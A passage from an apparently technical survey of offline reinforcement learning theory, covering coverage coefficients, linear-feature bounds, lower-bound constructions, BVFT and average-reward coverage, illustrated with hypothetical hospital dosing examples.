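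NEUBAY had the best mean score on 7 of 33 datasets, and three of those improvements were statistically significant. It averaged 80.1 on D4RL locomotion, close to the best conservative method's 83.6. Results depended strongly on the data. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage.

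The team also added pessimism back by subtracting a multiple λ of the models' disagreement from each simulated reward:

| λ | D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | NeoRL locomotion (9 datasets) | AntMaze (4 datasets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 12.0 |

Strong penalties clearly lowered scores. The comparison somewhat favours λ = 0, because the penalised runs used settings tuned without a penalty. The averages also hide large differences, such as on hopper-medium, where a suitable penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

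An advocate of pessimism can reply that the Bayesian guarantee brings back the term that pessimism removed. Ni and colleagues bound the loss by the error in evaluating the ideal policy plus the error in evaluating the Bayesian policy, so the log must cover both policies, though only in the weaker Bayesian sense. For an action missing from the log, the posterior depends entirely on prior assumptions, which in NEUBAY come from how 100 neural networks happen to extrapolate. Uehara and Sun's Bayesian method likewise has a guarantee that holds on average over the prior, not in the worst case.

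The two approaches also differ after training. The Bayesian agent does better in the bandit because it experiments once deployed, but in a hospital its experiments would be treatments that no logged patient received. Hospital records are also likely to have narrow coverage where doctors follow common protocols, and NEUBAY did worst on data with narrow coverage. Ni and colleagues recommend their method for settings where the agent can adapt during use, and suggest restoring the penalties where safety is critical.

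## Linear features and coverage that depends on the function class

If a policy takes an unlogged action, the two-process argument rules out any useful guarantee unless something restricts that action's reward. Suppose the patients in a log received either a low or a high dose of a drug, and a draft guideline gives everyone a medium dose, halfway between the two. The density ratio is infinite, but if the mean reward is a straight-line function of the dose, the medium dose's mean reward is the average of the two logged doses' mean rewards, so the log determines it.

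Coverage then depends on the function class F as well as on the policy and the data, because the log only has to cover the Bellman errors that functions in F can produce.

### Covering Bellman errors instead of state-action pairs

Write b_f = f − T^π f for the Bellman error of f. Jiang and Xie define an average-error coefficient and a squared-error coefficient:

C^avg = max_{f∈F} (E_{d^π}[b_f])² / E_μ[b_f²],

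C^sq = max_{f∈F} E_{d^π}[b_f²] / E_μ[b_f²].

The telescoping lemma and the first definition immediately give

|J_f(π) − J(π)| ≤ √C^avg · ‖b_f‖_{2,μ} / (1 − γ),

which is the central bound with √C^avg in place of the L2 norm of the ratio. C^sq, the coefficient from Bellman-consistent pessimism, controls the squared errors along the policy's path. Since the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, C^avg never exceeds C^sq.

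If F contains every function on a finite set of pairs and π stays inside the support, then b_f can be any function. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is exact when b_f = w^π, so C^avg is the second moment of the ratio. b_f can also be zero everywhere except at the pair with the largest ratio, so C^sq equals the ratio's sup norm, as Zhu and colleagues found. Only C^avg reduces to the second moment, although Jiang and Xie remark that both coefficients do in this case.

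Shrinking the function class F can lower the coefficients but never raise them. They can stay finite even when π visits state-action pairs outside the data's support, as long as no function in F has zero Bellman error on the logged data but nonzero Bellman error under π.

### Linear features under Bellman completeness

Suppose each state-action pair has a vector φ(s, a) of d features, and F consists of the weighted sums φ(s, a)ᵀθ. Under Bellman completeness, T^π f is also such a sum, so b_f = φᵀu for some vector u. Define

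m = E_{d^π}[φ], Σ_μ = E_μ[φφᵀ], Σ_π = E_{d^π}[φφᵀ].

The average Bellman error under π is uᵀm, and its mean square over the data is uᵀΣ_μu. If Σ_μ is invertible, applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the vectors Σ_μ^(1/2)u and Σ_μ^(−1/2)m gives

(uᵀm)² ≤ (uᵀΣ_μu) · (mᵀΣ_μ⁻¹m), and therefore C^avg ≤ mᵀΣ_μ⁻¹m.

For squared errors, substituting v = Σ_μ^(1/2)u gives

C^sq ≤ max_u (uᵀΣ_πu)/(uᵀΣ_μu) = λ_max(Σ_μ^(−1/2) Σ_π Σ_μ^(−1/2)),

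where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. Both bounds hold with equality if every direction u can occur as a Bellman error.

To apply this to the drug, measure the dose x on a scale where 0 is low and 1 is high, and use the features φ = (1 − x, x). Their weighted sums are the straight lines in x. There is only one decision, so T^π f is the mean reward, and completeness requires only that the mean reward be a straight line. If 80% of the rows have the low dose and 20% the high dose, Σ_μ is diagonal with entries 0.8 and 0.2. The medium dose has the features (½, ½), an equal mixture of the logged ones, and

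mᵀΣ_μ⁻¹m = 0.25/0.8 + 0.25/0.2 ≈ 1.56.

| Doses in the log | Policy | Second moment of the ratio | Largest ratio | C^avg | C^sq |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% low, 20% high | Half low, half high | 1.56 | 2.5 | 1.56 | 2.5 |
| 80% low, 20% high | Always medium | ∞ | ∞ | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| 80% low, 20% high | Always x = 2 | ∞ | ∞ | 21.25 | 21.25 |
| Medium only | Half low, half high | ∞ | ∞ | 1 | ∞ |

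The first two policies have the same average features and therefore the same C^avg. The dose x = 2 exceeds the high dose by as much as the high dose exceeds the low one. Its features are (−1, 2), and estimating its reward takes about 14 times as many rows as estimating the medium dose's reward.

In the last row of the table, the log says nothing about the slope of the line. A function with the wrong slope overestimates one dose and underestimates the other by the same amount. The errors cancel in the policy's return, so C^avg is 1, but they do not cancel when squared. The analyst can estimate the return of the half-and-half policy but cannot tell which of its two doses is better. (Here Σ_μ has no inverse, and the values come directly from the definitions.)

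Some analyses assume that λ_min(Σ_μ), the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_μ, is well above 0. If no feature vector is longer than 1, every policy's coefficient is then at most 1/λ_min(Σ_μ), which is 5 for the log with low and high doses. Jiang and Xie point out that with a separate indicator feature for each state-action pair, λ_min(Σ_μ) is the smallest data probability, so this bound is at least the number of pairs, even for a policy that matches the log exactly.

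The linear expression also describes the best achievable evaluation error. *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation* (Duan and Wang, 2020) proves an upper bound on this error and a nearly matching lower bound, both in terms of a chi-squared divergence restricted to the function class. For linear functions, 1 plus this restricted divergence corresponds to mᵀΣ_μ⁻¹m, just as 1 plus the ordinary divergence is the second moment of the ratio.

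Unlike w^π, the vector m is something the analyst can estimate from the log. Linear completeness implies that the expected next features are a linear function of the current ones, E[φ(s′, π) | s, a] = Mφ(s, a), where φ(s′, π) averages the features over the actions of π. If m₀ denotes the average features at the start, then

m = (1 − γ)m₀ + γMm, so m = (1 − γ)(I − γM)⁻¹m₀.

Regressing next features on current features estimates M, and the remaining calculation uses only arithmetic. Duan and Wang also give a confidence bound that is easy to compute.

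### The effective weight

The same expression comes out of reweighting the log. Any weight function w with E_μ[w·φ] = m converts averages over the data into averages under π for every linear Bellman error, because E_μ[w·φᵀu] = mᵀu. Try a weight that is itself linear, w = φᵀv. Then E_μ[w·φ] = Σ_μv, so v must be Σ_μ⁻¹m. This gives the effective weight

w_eff(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀ Σ_μ⁻¹ m,

whose second moment is

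E_μ[w_eff²] = mᵀ Σ_μ⁻¹ Σ_μ Σ_μ⁻¹ m = mᵀ Σ_μ⁻¹ m.

No valid weight has a smaller second moment than w_eff. If w is valid, the difference r = w − w_eff satisfies E_μ[r·φ] = 0 and hence E_μ[r·w_eff] = 0, so E_μ[w²] = E_μ[w_eff²] + E_μ[r²]. The density ratio is a valid weight whenever it is finite, so the linear coefficient never exceeds the density ratio's second moment.

For the medium dose, w_eff is 0.625 on low-dose rows and 2.5 on high-dose rows, so the weighted average of the rewards is ½R(0) + ½R(1). For x = 2, the weights are −1.25 and 10, and the weighted average is 2R(1) − R(0), which is the linear extrapolation beyond the data. A density ratio is never negative, so a weight class of plausible density ratios would not contain this weight function.

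Jiang and Xie use the effective weight to show that weighting methods such as MQL don't need a bounded density ratio, contrary to a common belief. MQL can use weights that are linear in φ, and its leading error term then depends on mᵀΣ_μ⁻¹m.

### The same quantity in other algorithms

Zanette and Wainwright (2022), in *Bellman Residual Orthogonalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, turn such weights into confidence intervals. Their method takes a set of test functions g with values between −1 and 1 and keeps a candidate f only if, for every g,

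|(1/n) Σ g(s, a) · (f(s, a) − r − γf(s′, π))| ≤ √(ρ/n) · √(‖g‖²_n + λ).

Here ‖g‖²_n is the average of g² over the log, ρ grows with the logarithm of the sizes of the classes, and λ is of order ρ/n. Dividing by the size of g puts all tests on the same scale, and λ limits the influence of tests that are almost zero on the logged rows. The smallest and largest J_f(π) among the remaining functions form the interval. Its width is proportional to √(K^π · ρ/n)/(1 − γ), where the off-policy cost coefficient is

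K^π = max_f (E_{d^π}[b_f])² / ((1 + λ)ρ/n),

with the maximum over functions that pass a version of the tests based on exact averages. The numerator is the one in C^avg, but the denominator is the error that the tests tolerate.

The choice of tests determines which familiar coefficient bounds K^π. If the ratio w^π, scaled down to at most 1, is among the tests, K^π is at most the ratio's second moment plus a term that shrinks with n. If the tests include all Bellman errors of F, K^π is at most a constant times C^avg. For linear features, Zanette and Wainwright use only d tests, along the eigenvectors of the log's feature matrix, so that a quadratic program with 2d constraints can compute the interval. Under completeness, K^π is then at most of order d · mᵀΣ_μ⁻¹m, where Σ_μ is regularised. An analyst can also combine several sets of tests to obtain the smallest of their coefficients, but this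 makes ρ larger.

In hybrid reinforcement learning, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid RL*, use a transfer coefficient for problems with H steps:

C_π = max{0, max_f Σ_h E_{d_h^π}[Tf_{h+1} − f_h] / √(Σ_h E_{μ_h}[(Tf_{h+1} − f_h)²])}.

This coefficient is on the scale of the norm, so its square is comparable to C^avg. Only undervaluation counts, because the coefficient applies to the comparison policy, and overvaluing that policy does not make the algorithm reject it. Song and colleagues bound C_π for linear features by the square root of the largest E_{d_h^π}[φᵀΣ_{μ_h}⁻¹φ] over the steps, but the bound needs an extra factor of √H because the coefficient sums errors over steps. With a single constant feature and a Bellman error of 1 at every step, the coefficient is H/√H = √H, while their bound gives 1.

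Their algorithm, Hy-Q, uses FQI as its offline algorithm and adds new episodes to the log much as H2O does. Like H2O, it needs the log to cover only the optimal policy π*. If F is complete and the process has bilinear rank d, a measure of its complexity, Hy-Q needs on the order of C_{π*}² V_max² H³ d log(|F|/δ)/ε² samples to come within ε of π*, up to further logarithmic factors.

Some methods cannot benefit when errors cancel. PEVI, a pessimistic version of FQI that Jin and colleagues proposed in 2020, subtracts a margin proportional to √(φᵀΣ_μ⁻¹φ) from each estimated value. These margins are never negative, so they add up along the path. According to Jiang and Xie, coverage in PEVI's guarantee is measured roughly by (E_{d^π}[√(φᵀΣ_μ⁻¹φ)])². For the half-and-half policy in the first row of the table, this is 2.81 instead of 1.56. PEVI also needs more than completeness, because subtracting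 the margins produces functions outside F. The usual assumption is that T maps every function, not just those in F, to a linear one.

### Extrapolation without completeness

The coefficient for the medium dose is finite because we assume the mean rewards lie on a straight line. Suppose the true mean rewards are 0.3 for the low dose, 0.8 for the medium dose and 0.5 for the high dose, because the low dose does too little and the high dose has side effects. The fitted line is exact for the doses in the log but predicts 0.4 for the medium dose. This error of 0.4 remains with unlimited data, and it can't be detected from the fit or from C^avg, which is still 1.56 when computed from the features.

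The analyst could add a third feature, x(1 − x), which lets the line bend. This feature is 0 at both logged doses and ¼ at the medium dose, so a function can now be wrong about the medium dose without any Bellman error on the log, and both coefficients become infinite. Adding features never lowers the linear coefficients. In the extreme case of one indicator feature per state-action pair, m lists the probabilities d^π(s, a), Σ_μ is diagonal with entries μ(s, a), and mᵀΣ_μ⁻¹m is again the second moment of the ratio. The eigenvalue bound for C^sq becomes the sup norm. The linear coefficients therefore lose their advantage over the density ratio for rich classes.

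The linear coefficient can also be misleading when there are several decisions. In the variant of the clinic on which FQI diverged, the only feature is 1 for "ill" and 2 for "recovered", γ is 0.9 and the true values are 0. If half the rows come from each state, m = 1.9 and Σ_μ = 2.5, so m²/Σ_μ is only 1.44. But the derivation of the linear bound does not apply, because the Bellman errors of θ·(1, 2) are −0.8θ and 0.2θ, which are not a multiple of (1, 2).

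Least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD) avoids the divergence by solving directly for the point at which the regressions would settle:

θ = A⁻¹ E_μ[φ·r], with A = E_μ[φ(s, a)(φ(s, a) − γφ(s′, π))ᵀ].

Jiang and Xie show that realizability is enough here, provided that A is safely invertible. In the clinic example, A is −0.2, so LSTD finds the correct θ = 0 with unlimited data. But if two-thirds of the rows come from "recovered", A is 0 and every θ solves the equation, even though the second moment of the density ratio improves from 1.64 to 1.25. Little is known about when A is safely invertible, except when the data come from the steady state of π itself.

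Zanette and Wainwright's bound for linear features without completeness does reflect this failure. It replaces m with E_{d^π}[φ − γφ(s′, π)] and Σ_μ with a matrix built from A. In the clinic example, ignoring constants and regularisation, the bound equals 0.01 · Σ_μ/A², which is 0.625 for the even split and infinite when two-thirds of the rows come from "recovered".

If F contains Q^π only approximately, estimation can also magnify the approximation error. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a finding by Amortila and colleagues that LSTD achieves essentially the smallest possible magnification in most settings. The exception is a log that covers every state, where estimating each state separately removes the approximation error but requires data that grows with the number of states.

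### Tests with pre-trained features

Whether learned features come close to completeness is an empirical question. Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021), in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, tested this indirectly by measuring how evaluation errors responded to changes in the data. They used the fixed-policy version of FQI, in which each round multiplies the existing error in θ by the matrix γL, where

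L = Σ_μ⁻¹ E_μ[φ(s, a) φ(s′, π)ᵀ].

In the clinic with an even split, γL is 0.9 · 3/2.5 = 1.08, the growth factor found earlier. Under completeness, L amounts to averaging over next states, which cannot increase the largest error. Without completeness, Wang and colleagues prove a guarantee for small distribution shifts, where the second-moment matrix of the next features is at most C times Σ_μ in every direction, with C below 1/γ². At γ = 0.99, this means the matrix can exceed Σ_μ by only about 2% in any direction.

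Covering every feature direction is not enough to control the error. In a simulation with 100 random features, γ = 0.99 and either 100 or 200 noiseless transitions, the error grew exponentially over 100 rounds, though more slowly with 200 transitions.

The main experiments used six standard control tasks: CartPole, MountainCar and four simulated robots. For each task, Wang and colleagues trained a policy online and took the final policy as the target. The features were the last hidden layer of the trained value network, which should represent the target's value function well. Each log contained 1 million samples from the target policy itself, plus samples from random behaviour or from one of four weaker policies. They repeated the process five times and measured the root-mean-square error at 100 randomly chosen states. For LSTD on two of the robots, the errors were:

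| Random samples added | Hopper (mean value 321) | Walker2d (mean value 337) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 13.9 |
| 0.5 million | 9.4 | 32.7 |
| 1 million | 13.2 | 45.6 |
| 2 million | 16.9 | 67.8 |

Poor coverage does not explain this. With 2 million random samples, a third of the log still comes from the target policy, so the density ratio relative to the target's own data is at most 3, and so is its second moment. The log also has three times as many rows. Under completeness, the required sample size is proportional to the second moment, so the extra rows should offset any increase in it and leave the guarantee no worse. Instead, the error on Hopper rose almost eightfold. Wang and colleagues note that importance sampling with the correct weights would have worked on these logs.

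FQI also generally did worse as random data were added, with both pre-trained and random features. With data from the weaker policies, the researchers compared FQI's error with the difference in value between the target policy and the weaker one. The error was smaller in only 5 of 24 comparisons, four of them on HalfCheetah, and it exceeded 1,000 in nine of the 24. These results are favourable to the methods because the researchers chose the regularisation strength with the smallest true error, which an analyst with only logged data could not do.

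Wang and colleagues conclude that the features approximately satisfy realizability but not completeness. The exponential growth of some FQI errors supports this. But the networks may also have represented the target's values poorly in states that only random behaviour reaches, so realizability would fail there too. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. Under either one, the errors come from the features and not from the density ratio.

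Later work has tried to improve the features themselves. *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats a value network as a set of features followed by a linear layer, and pre-trains it to keep the features' rank high so that the linear layer can represent more functions. This reduces the approximation error but does not ensure completeness. If the new features extend the old ones, the logged data must also cover more directions.

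## Problems that stay hard although the density ratio is bounded

With good coverage, a small Bellman error on the logged data implies a small error in the return, but coverage does not help the analyst find a function with a small Bellman error. Most earlier guarantees for finding one relied on Bellman completeness or a suitable weight class, which both go beyond realizability.

Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that realizability and a bounded density ratio are not enough on their own. They could not prove it, but they showed which proofs would fail. A large family M of possible processes is not enough to make the problem hard, because a learner who knows the family can build a complete function class from it and needs a number of rows that grows only with log|M|. They therefore let the learner see each state only through its value profile, the list of values that the candidate functions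 give it. Even then, a counterexample would need a very large state space. If the class is realizable, the learner can merge states that have the same profile, because they also have the same optimal values. With evenly spread data, the number of rows required then grows only polynomially with the number of states.

### Two families of processes with the same log

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* with a process in which only the first decision matters. It can be pictured as a hospital's choice between two drugs. The standard drug leads to a state W, which earns the same known reward at every step. The new drug leads to one of many intermediate conditions, drawn uniformly at random from a hidden subset I. From a condition in I, the patient moves to X with probability α and otherwise to Y. From a condition outside I, which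 no policy can reach, the patient would move to Z with probability β and otherwise to Y. X earns 1 per step, Y earns 0 and Z earns α/β. The expected reward per step after this move is α · 1 = α from a condition in I and β · (α/β) = α from one outside it, so all the intermediate conditions have the same value.

| | First family | Second family |
|---|---|---|
| Share of conditions in I | ½ | ¼ |
| α, chance of X from inside I | ¼ | ½ |
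| β, chance of Z from outside I | ¾ | ½ |
| Reward at Z | ⅓ | 1 |
| Value of the standard drug, as a share of V_max | 3γ²/8 | 3γ²/8 |
| Value of the new drug, as a share of V_max | γ²/4 | γ²/2 |

Each family contains one process for every possible choice of I. The choice of I does not affect any value, so the function class needs only two functions, one per family. This class even contains Q^π for every policy π, since later actions have no effect.

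One eighth of the log's rows start from the initial state, half from the intermediate conditions, three eighths from W, X and Y, and none from Z. No policy has a density ratio above 16 at any step. For the policy that gives the new drug and then chooses between the two actions with equal probability, the second moment of the ratio at γ = 0.9 is about 3.5 in the first family and 2.8 in the second.

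It is still impossible to tell from the log which drug is better. X follows an intermediate condition in ½ · ¼ = ⅛ of such rows in the first family and in ¼ · ½ = ⅛ in the second. Z follows in ⅜ of them in both families, and Y in the remaining half. The logged rewards are also the same. A single row starting from Z would show which drug is better, but the log has none.

The only other clue is a repeated condition. If the new drug led to a condition in one row, that condition must be in I, and a second row starting from it shows where members of I tend to go. Such repeats are rare until the number of rows n approaches the square root of the number of states S. Foster and colleagues prove that with up to (S − 5)^(1/3)/20 rows, every algorithm has an expected loss of at least γ²V_max/32 on some process in the two families. That is half the expected loss from choosing between the drugs by coin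 toss. If the state consists of 73 yes-or-no measurements, S is about 9 · 10²¹, and the result covers datasets of a million rows.

Suppose the true process belongs to the second family and the analyst tests the first family's function. As a share of V_max, the function's Bellman error is −γ/4 inside I and γ/12 outside. These errors average to zero over the logged conditions, because ¼ · ¼ = ¾ · 1/12. But the new drug leads only to conditions inside I, so the errors do not cancel under that drug.

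Squaring the errors would prevent the cancellation, but the corrected loss needs a helper function that takes different values inside and outside I. The helper class G must contain one such function for every possible I, so log|G| grows in proportion to S. Weighting methods such as MQL have the same difficulty, because the density ratio also depends on I.

Foster and colleagues call the cause over-coverage. If the log contained only conditions that the new drug can produce, one could estimate α directly from the frequency of X, but the extra rows from unreachable conditions hide it. A hospital that was free to experiment could try both drugs, and the number of patients it needed would not depend on S.

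### Logs that a real policy could produce

An obvious objection is that no hospital could record patients in unreachable conditions. Foster and colleagues answer it with a second construction, in which the data are a mixture of distributions that policies can produce. They replace Z with another layer of conditions that has its own hidden subset, and repeat this many times, so that patients reach the final Z with only a tiny probability. Up to a constant, the number of rows required is at least the smallest of

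S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ)),

where C is a bound on the sup-norm concentrability. The result is weaker than it looks for moderate C. The second term exceeds a million only when C is at least 640.

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) also object that the hard case depends on a log that covers only the first two steps of the process. They study evaluation of a fixed policy π when the log covers every step, and trace the difficulty to merging states with equal values.

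The example has H steps with three states each, x₁, x₂ and x₃. Under π, a patient in x₁ moves to x₂, then to x₃, and stays there. Half the patients start in x₃ and nearly all the others in x₁. The behaviour policy usually takes another action, which moves half of the patients in x₁ and x₂ to x₃ and keeps the ratio of x₁ to x₂ the same among the rest. From the third step on, all patients under π are in x₃, and so are at least half of the logged patients. The largest density ratio over all steps is of order H³.

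Now suppose the function class gives x₁ and x₂ the same values, so the analyst has to merge them. Most logged patients in the merged group are in x₁, and π keeps those patients in the group for another step. In the merged process, a patient treated under π therefore appears to stay in the group with probability at least (H − 1)/(H + 2) at every step. With H = 20, at least 2.7% of patients treated under π still appear to be there at step 20, compared with about one in a million logged patients. The density ratio of the merged process, C̄, which Jia and colleagues call aggregated concentrability, thus grows exponentially with H, although the true ratio does not. They prove that estimating the return to within ε can require on the order of C̄/ε rows, up to logarithmic factors.

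Complete trajectories would solve this problem, because they show where patients are two steps later. Jia and colleagues therefore modify the process by adding K copies of each step. In all but the last copy, one action leaves the state unchanged and the other replaces it with a random draw from the logged states at that step. The behaviour policy picks each action with probability 1/2. With K = 20, the chance that it never picks the replacement at a given step is about 1 in 524,000, so a trajectory is almost the same as a list of unrelated transitions. In these copies, π always leaves the state unchanged, so its return stays the same, and the density ratios at most double. The number of trajectories required is still exponential in H.

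The theorem rules out a general guarantee for trajectory data, but trajectories may help in processes where no action resets the state at random. Medical treatment is an example, since no treatment replaces a patient with a randomly chosen one from the same day of their stay. Jia and colleagues leave open whether trajectories help in such processes, and whether the result extends from evaluation to learning.

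### A tournament between value functions

Merging states is also the basis of an algorithm that needs only realizability. Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, call it the batch value-function tournament (BVFT). It compares candidates two at a time. For f_i and f_j, it groups the state-action pairs on which each function is constant, or nearly so. It then fits the targets r + γ max_{a′} f_i(s′, a′) by their average within each group. Write T_{ij} f_i for this fit. As *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) puts it in a formula, the score of f_i is its worst result against any opponent:

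max_j ‖f_i − T_{ij} f_i‖_{2,μ}.

If Q* is one of the two functions, it is constant on every group, so averaging within groups does not change it. This averaging also cannot magnify an error, unlike the linear regression that made FQI diverge in the clinic example. With unlimited data that cover every pair, Q* therefore has a score of 0, and every other candidate has a positive score because of its comparison with Q*.

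In the three-state clinic, BVFT can separate the true values (0.5, 2, 0) from the rival (0.4, 1.6, 0), which the corrected squared loss could not do. The two functions give a different pair of values in each state, so BVFT puts each state in its own group. The rival's score is then its actual root-mean-square Bellman error, 0.115.

A stronger coverage condition does the work here. Xie and Jiang require that P(s′ | s, a) ≤ C · μ(s′) for every possible transition, including transitions from states that no policy reaches. This is called pushforward concentrability. Foster and colleagues' first construction violates it because Z follows unreachable conditions but has no rows of its own. Jia and colleagues prove that the aggregated coefficient never exceeds the pushforward one, and that a version of BVFT for evaluation needs on the order of

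C̄ · H⁶ · log(|F|/δ) / ε⁴

rows. Halving the error thus takes 16 times as much data. C̄ here is the largest aggregated coefficient over all pairs of candidates.

The pushforward condition is demanding when transitions are deterministic, because each possible next state must make up at least 1/C of the data, so there can be at most C of them. But with deterministic transitions, the next state adds no noise to the squared Bellman error, and Foster and colleagues note that realizability and ordinary concentrability are sufficient. The hard cases are those where outcomes are random and some of them are missing from the log as starting states.

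BVFT is also slow because it compares every pair of functions. With 1,000 candidates there are about 500,000 pairs, and with a million there are about 500 billion, so BVFT is more practical for choosing among a few trained value functions than for training one.

### Covering features without covering states

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved an exponential lower bound a year before the conjecture was settled, but under a weaker form of coverage. They assume that every policy's action-value function is linear in d known features and that the log covers every feature direction, with λ_min(Σ_μ) at least of order 1/d. Evaluating a policy can still require a number of rows exponential in the horizon. With only one decision, the same assumptions reduce the problem to ordinary regression, which needs only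 polynomially many rows.

These problems stay hard because errors grow geometrically from step to step. Suppose there are four features, and each logged pair has one feature equal to 1 and the others equal to 0. The policy then moves to a pair whose features all equal ½. If sampling noise makes all four coefficients too high by e, the estimated value of that next pair is too high by 4 · ½ · e = 2e. The regression targets one step earlier include this estimate, so all four coefficients at that step are too high by 2e. The error doubles at each step and grows about a million-fold over 20 steps.

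The density ratio is infinite in this example because the log never contains the pair with mixed features. Foster and colleagues call such cases under-coverage. They also explain why the earlier constructions could not prove the conjecture. Those constructions have deterministic transitions, so they would be easy to solve from a log with bounded concentrability, if one existed.

### Knowing the optimal values but not the right action

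The pessimistic guarantees for single-policy coverage, where the log covers only the optimal policy, assumed that the class contains Q^π for every candidate policy. Many practical methods, such as Conservative Q-Learning, approximate only Q*. In *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, Liu, Snyder and Wei prove that realizability of Q* and Bellman completeness are together insufficient under single-policy coverage.

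In this construction, the first action is u or v. One has mean reward ½ and leads to a condition in group A, and the other has mean reward ½ + Δ and leads to a condition in group B. Patients in group A then move to state s_A, and those in group B move to state s_B. Action z earns 1 in s_B and 0 in s_A. In s_A, one of the actions x and y earns 1 and the other has a reward of −2. In the log, u and v are equally frequent and the final action is always z. The optimal policy goes to s_B and takes z, so its density ratio relative to the log is at most 2.

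Someone who knows the right action can earn 1 in either final state, so all conditions in both groups have the same optimal value, and four functions are enough for a complete class. But the analyst does not know whether x or y is right in s_A, and should avoid that state. To learn whether u or v leads to s_B, the analyst needs about 1/Δ² rows using the small difference in rewards, or about √S rows waiting for a condition to appear twice. Until then, guessing between u and v and finishing with z loses ½ + Δ/2 on average. With Δ = 0.01 and 100 million states, both methods take about 10,000 rows. In an ordinary bandit, confusing two actions whose rewards differ by 0.01 would lose only 0.01.

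A value gap, meaning that the best action in every state beats the next best by at least Δ, restores learnability when it comes with a way to control Bellman errors. To see how, take all functions that pass a test on the log, such as a small corrected loss, and choose the one, f, that predicts the lowest optimal return. Q* passes the test, so this prediction is at most J(π*). For H steps without discounting, following π* from the starting state s₁ gives

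max_a f(s₁, a) − J(π*) = E_{π*}[Σ_h (max_a f(s_h, a) − f(s_h, a_h))] + E_{π*}[Σ_h (f − Tf)(s_h, a_h)] ≤ 0.

If f has a gap of Δ, every step at which π* and the greedy policy of f choose different actions adds at least Δ to the first sum. The expected number of disagreements is therefore at most B/Δ, where B is the absolute value of the second term. The two policies earn the same reward when they never disagree, so with rewards between 0 and 1 the loss is at most H · B/Δ. The only policy that appears in B is π*, so single-policy coverage is enough to bound B.

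A gap between action values lets a learner choose correctly despite small value errors, but the learner still relies on completeness or a weight class to make those errors small. A gap alone therefore does not help with Foster and colleagues' processes, even though the two drugs there differ in value by γ²V_max/8.

Chen and Jiang (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability*, combined a gap with a weight class. The argument above uses the gap of the chosen function f, which may be much smaller than that of Q*. According to Liu, Snyder and Wei, the 2022 method needs to know the true gap or collect new data to avoid this problem. Their own method instead chooses a random mixture of policies by its worst-case loss over the plausible models, less a penalty on models that fit the remaining functions poorly. With a penalty weight λ, the loss is at most

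H²/(2λΔ²) + 2λD,

where Δ is now the gap of Q*, and D is the largest squared average Bellman error of the remaining functions under π*. Under completeness and single-policy coverage, D is of order 1/n. Setting λ = √n makes both terms fall like 1/√n, and the analyst does not need to know Δ.

Two other conditions can replace the gap. With continuous actions, where nearby choices have almost equal values, the value need only fall quickly enough with distance from the best action. Alternatively, a penalty for departing from a reference policy can make the best choice unique and stable, but the guarantee then applies to the penalised return. Each condition must still be combined with completeness, a suitable weight class or low Bellman rank, which limits how many ways average Bellman errors can vary across policies. The low-rank option also requires a special kind of log and a different measure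 of coverage, and the paper proves that learning with a polynomial amount of data is impossible if either is dropped.

### Long-run average reward

In a process that runs indefinitely, the goal may be the long-run average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. As γ approaches 1, a policy's visitation distribution approaches its long-run distribution, which gives no weight to transient states, the ones the policy eventually leaves for good. The density ratio for the long-run distribution can therefore be bounded even if the log does not cover these states, but learning a good policy may still require covering them.

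*Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (Zurek, Zamir and Chen, 2025) shows that it must if the guarantee is to depend only on the complexity of the comparison policy. In the paper's two-state example, state 1 earns 1 per step and state 2 earns 0. Each state has two actions, "stay" and "leave". "Stay" always keeps the current state. "Leave" switches from state 1 to state 2 with probability 1/m, and from state 2 to state 1 with probability 1/T. The best policy stays in state 1 and leaves state 2.

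Let m be 1,000,000 and T be 100, and suppose the log has m rows for each action in state 1 and T rows for each action in state 2. In the long run, the best policy always takes "stay" in state 1. That state-action pair makes up almost half of the log, so the second moment of the policy's density ratio is 2.0002. But with a probability of about 13%, the log contains no move between the states. "Stay" and "leave" then look identical, and an algorithm may choose to leave state 1 and stay in state 2, which gives a long-run average reward of 0 instead of 1. With γ = 0.99 and a start in state 1, the same mistake would reduce the discounted return by only 0.01%, because the move to state 2 is so rare.

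More rows from state 1 do not remove the problem, since m can be arbitrarily large. A few more from state 2 do. With 1,000 rows of "leave" there, the chance of never seeing a return to state 1 is 0.004%. Zurek and colleagues turn this into a general guarantee for finite state spaces. Let T_hit be the expected time the optimal policy needs to reach a suitably chosen state from the worst starting point, which is 100 in the example. For the optimal action in each state, the log must contain m times the state's long-run probability, plus a number of rows of order T_hit². A pessimistic algorithm then has a loss in average reward of order

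√(S · (h + 1)/m),

up to logarithmic factors. Here m is any number for which the condition holds, and h is the largest difference between two starting states in the total reward the optimal policy collects relative to its long-run average.

The number of extra rows needed for transient states does not grow with m, apart from a logarithmic factor. Zurek and colleagues prove that order T_hit extra rows are not always enough, which leaves a gap between T_hit and T_hit². Earlier guarantees required coverage of only the long-run distribution, but they depended on a constant set by the slowest or most complex of all policies. This constant grows with m in the hard examples, so those guarantees remain valid but are too loose to be useful.

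## Fine-tuning language models with KL and chi-squared penalties

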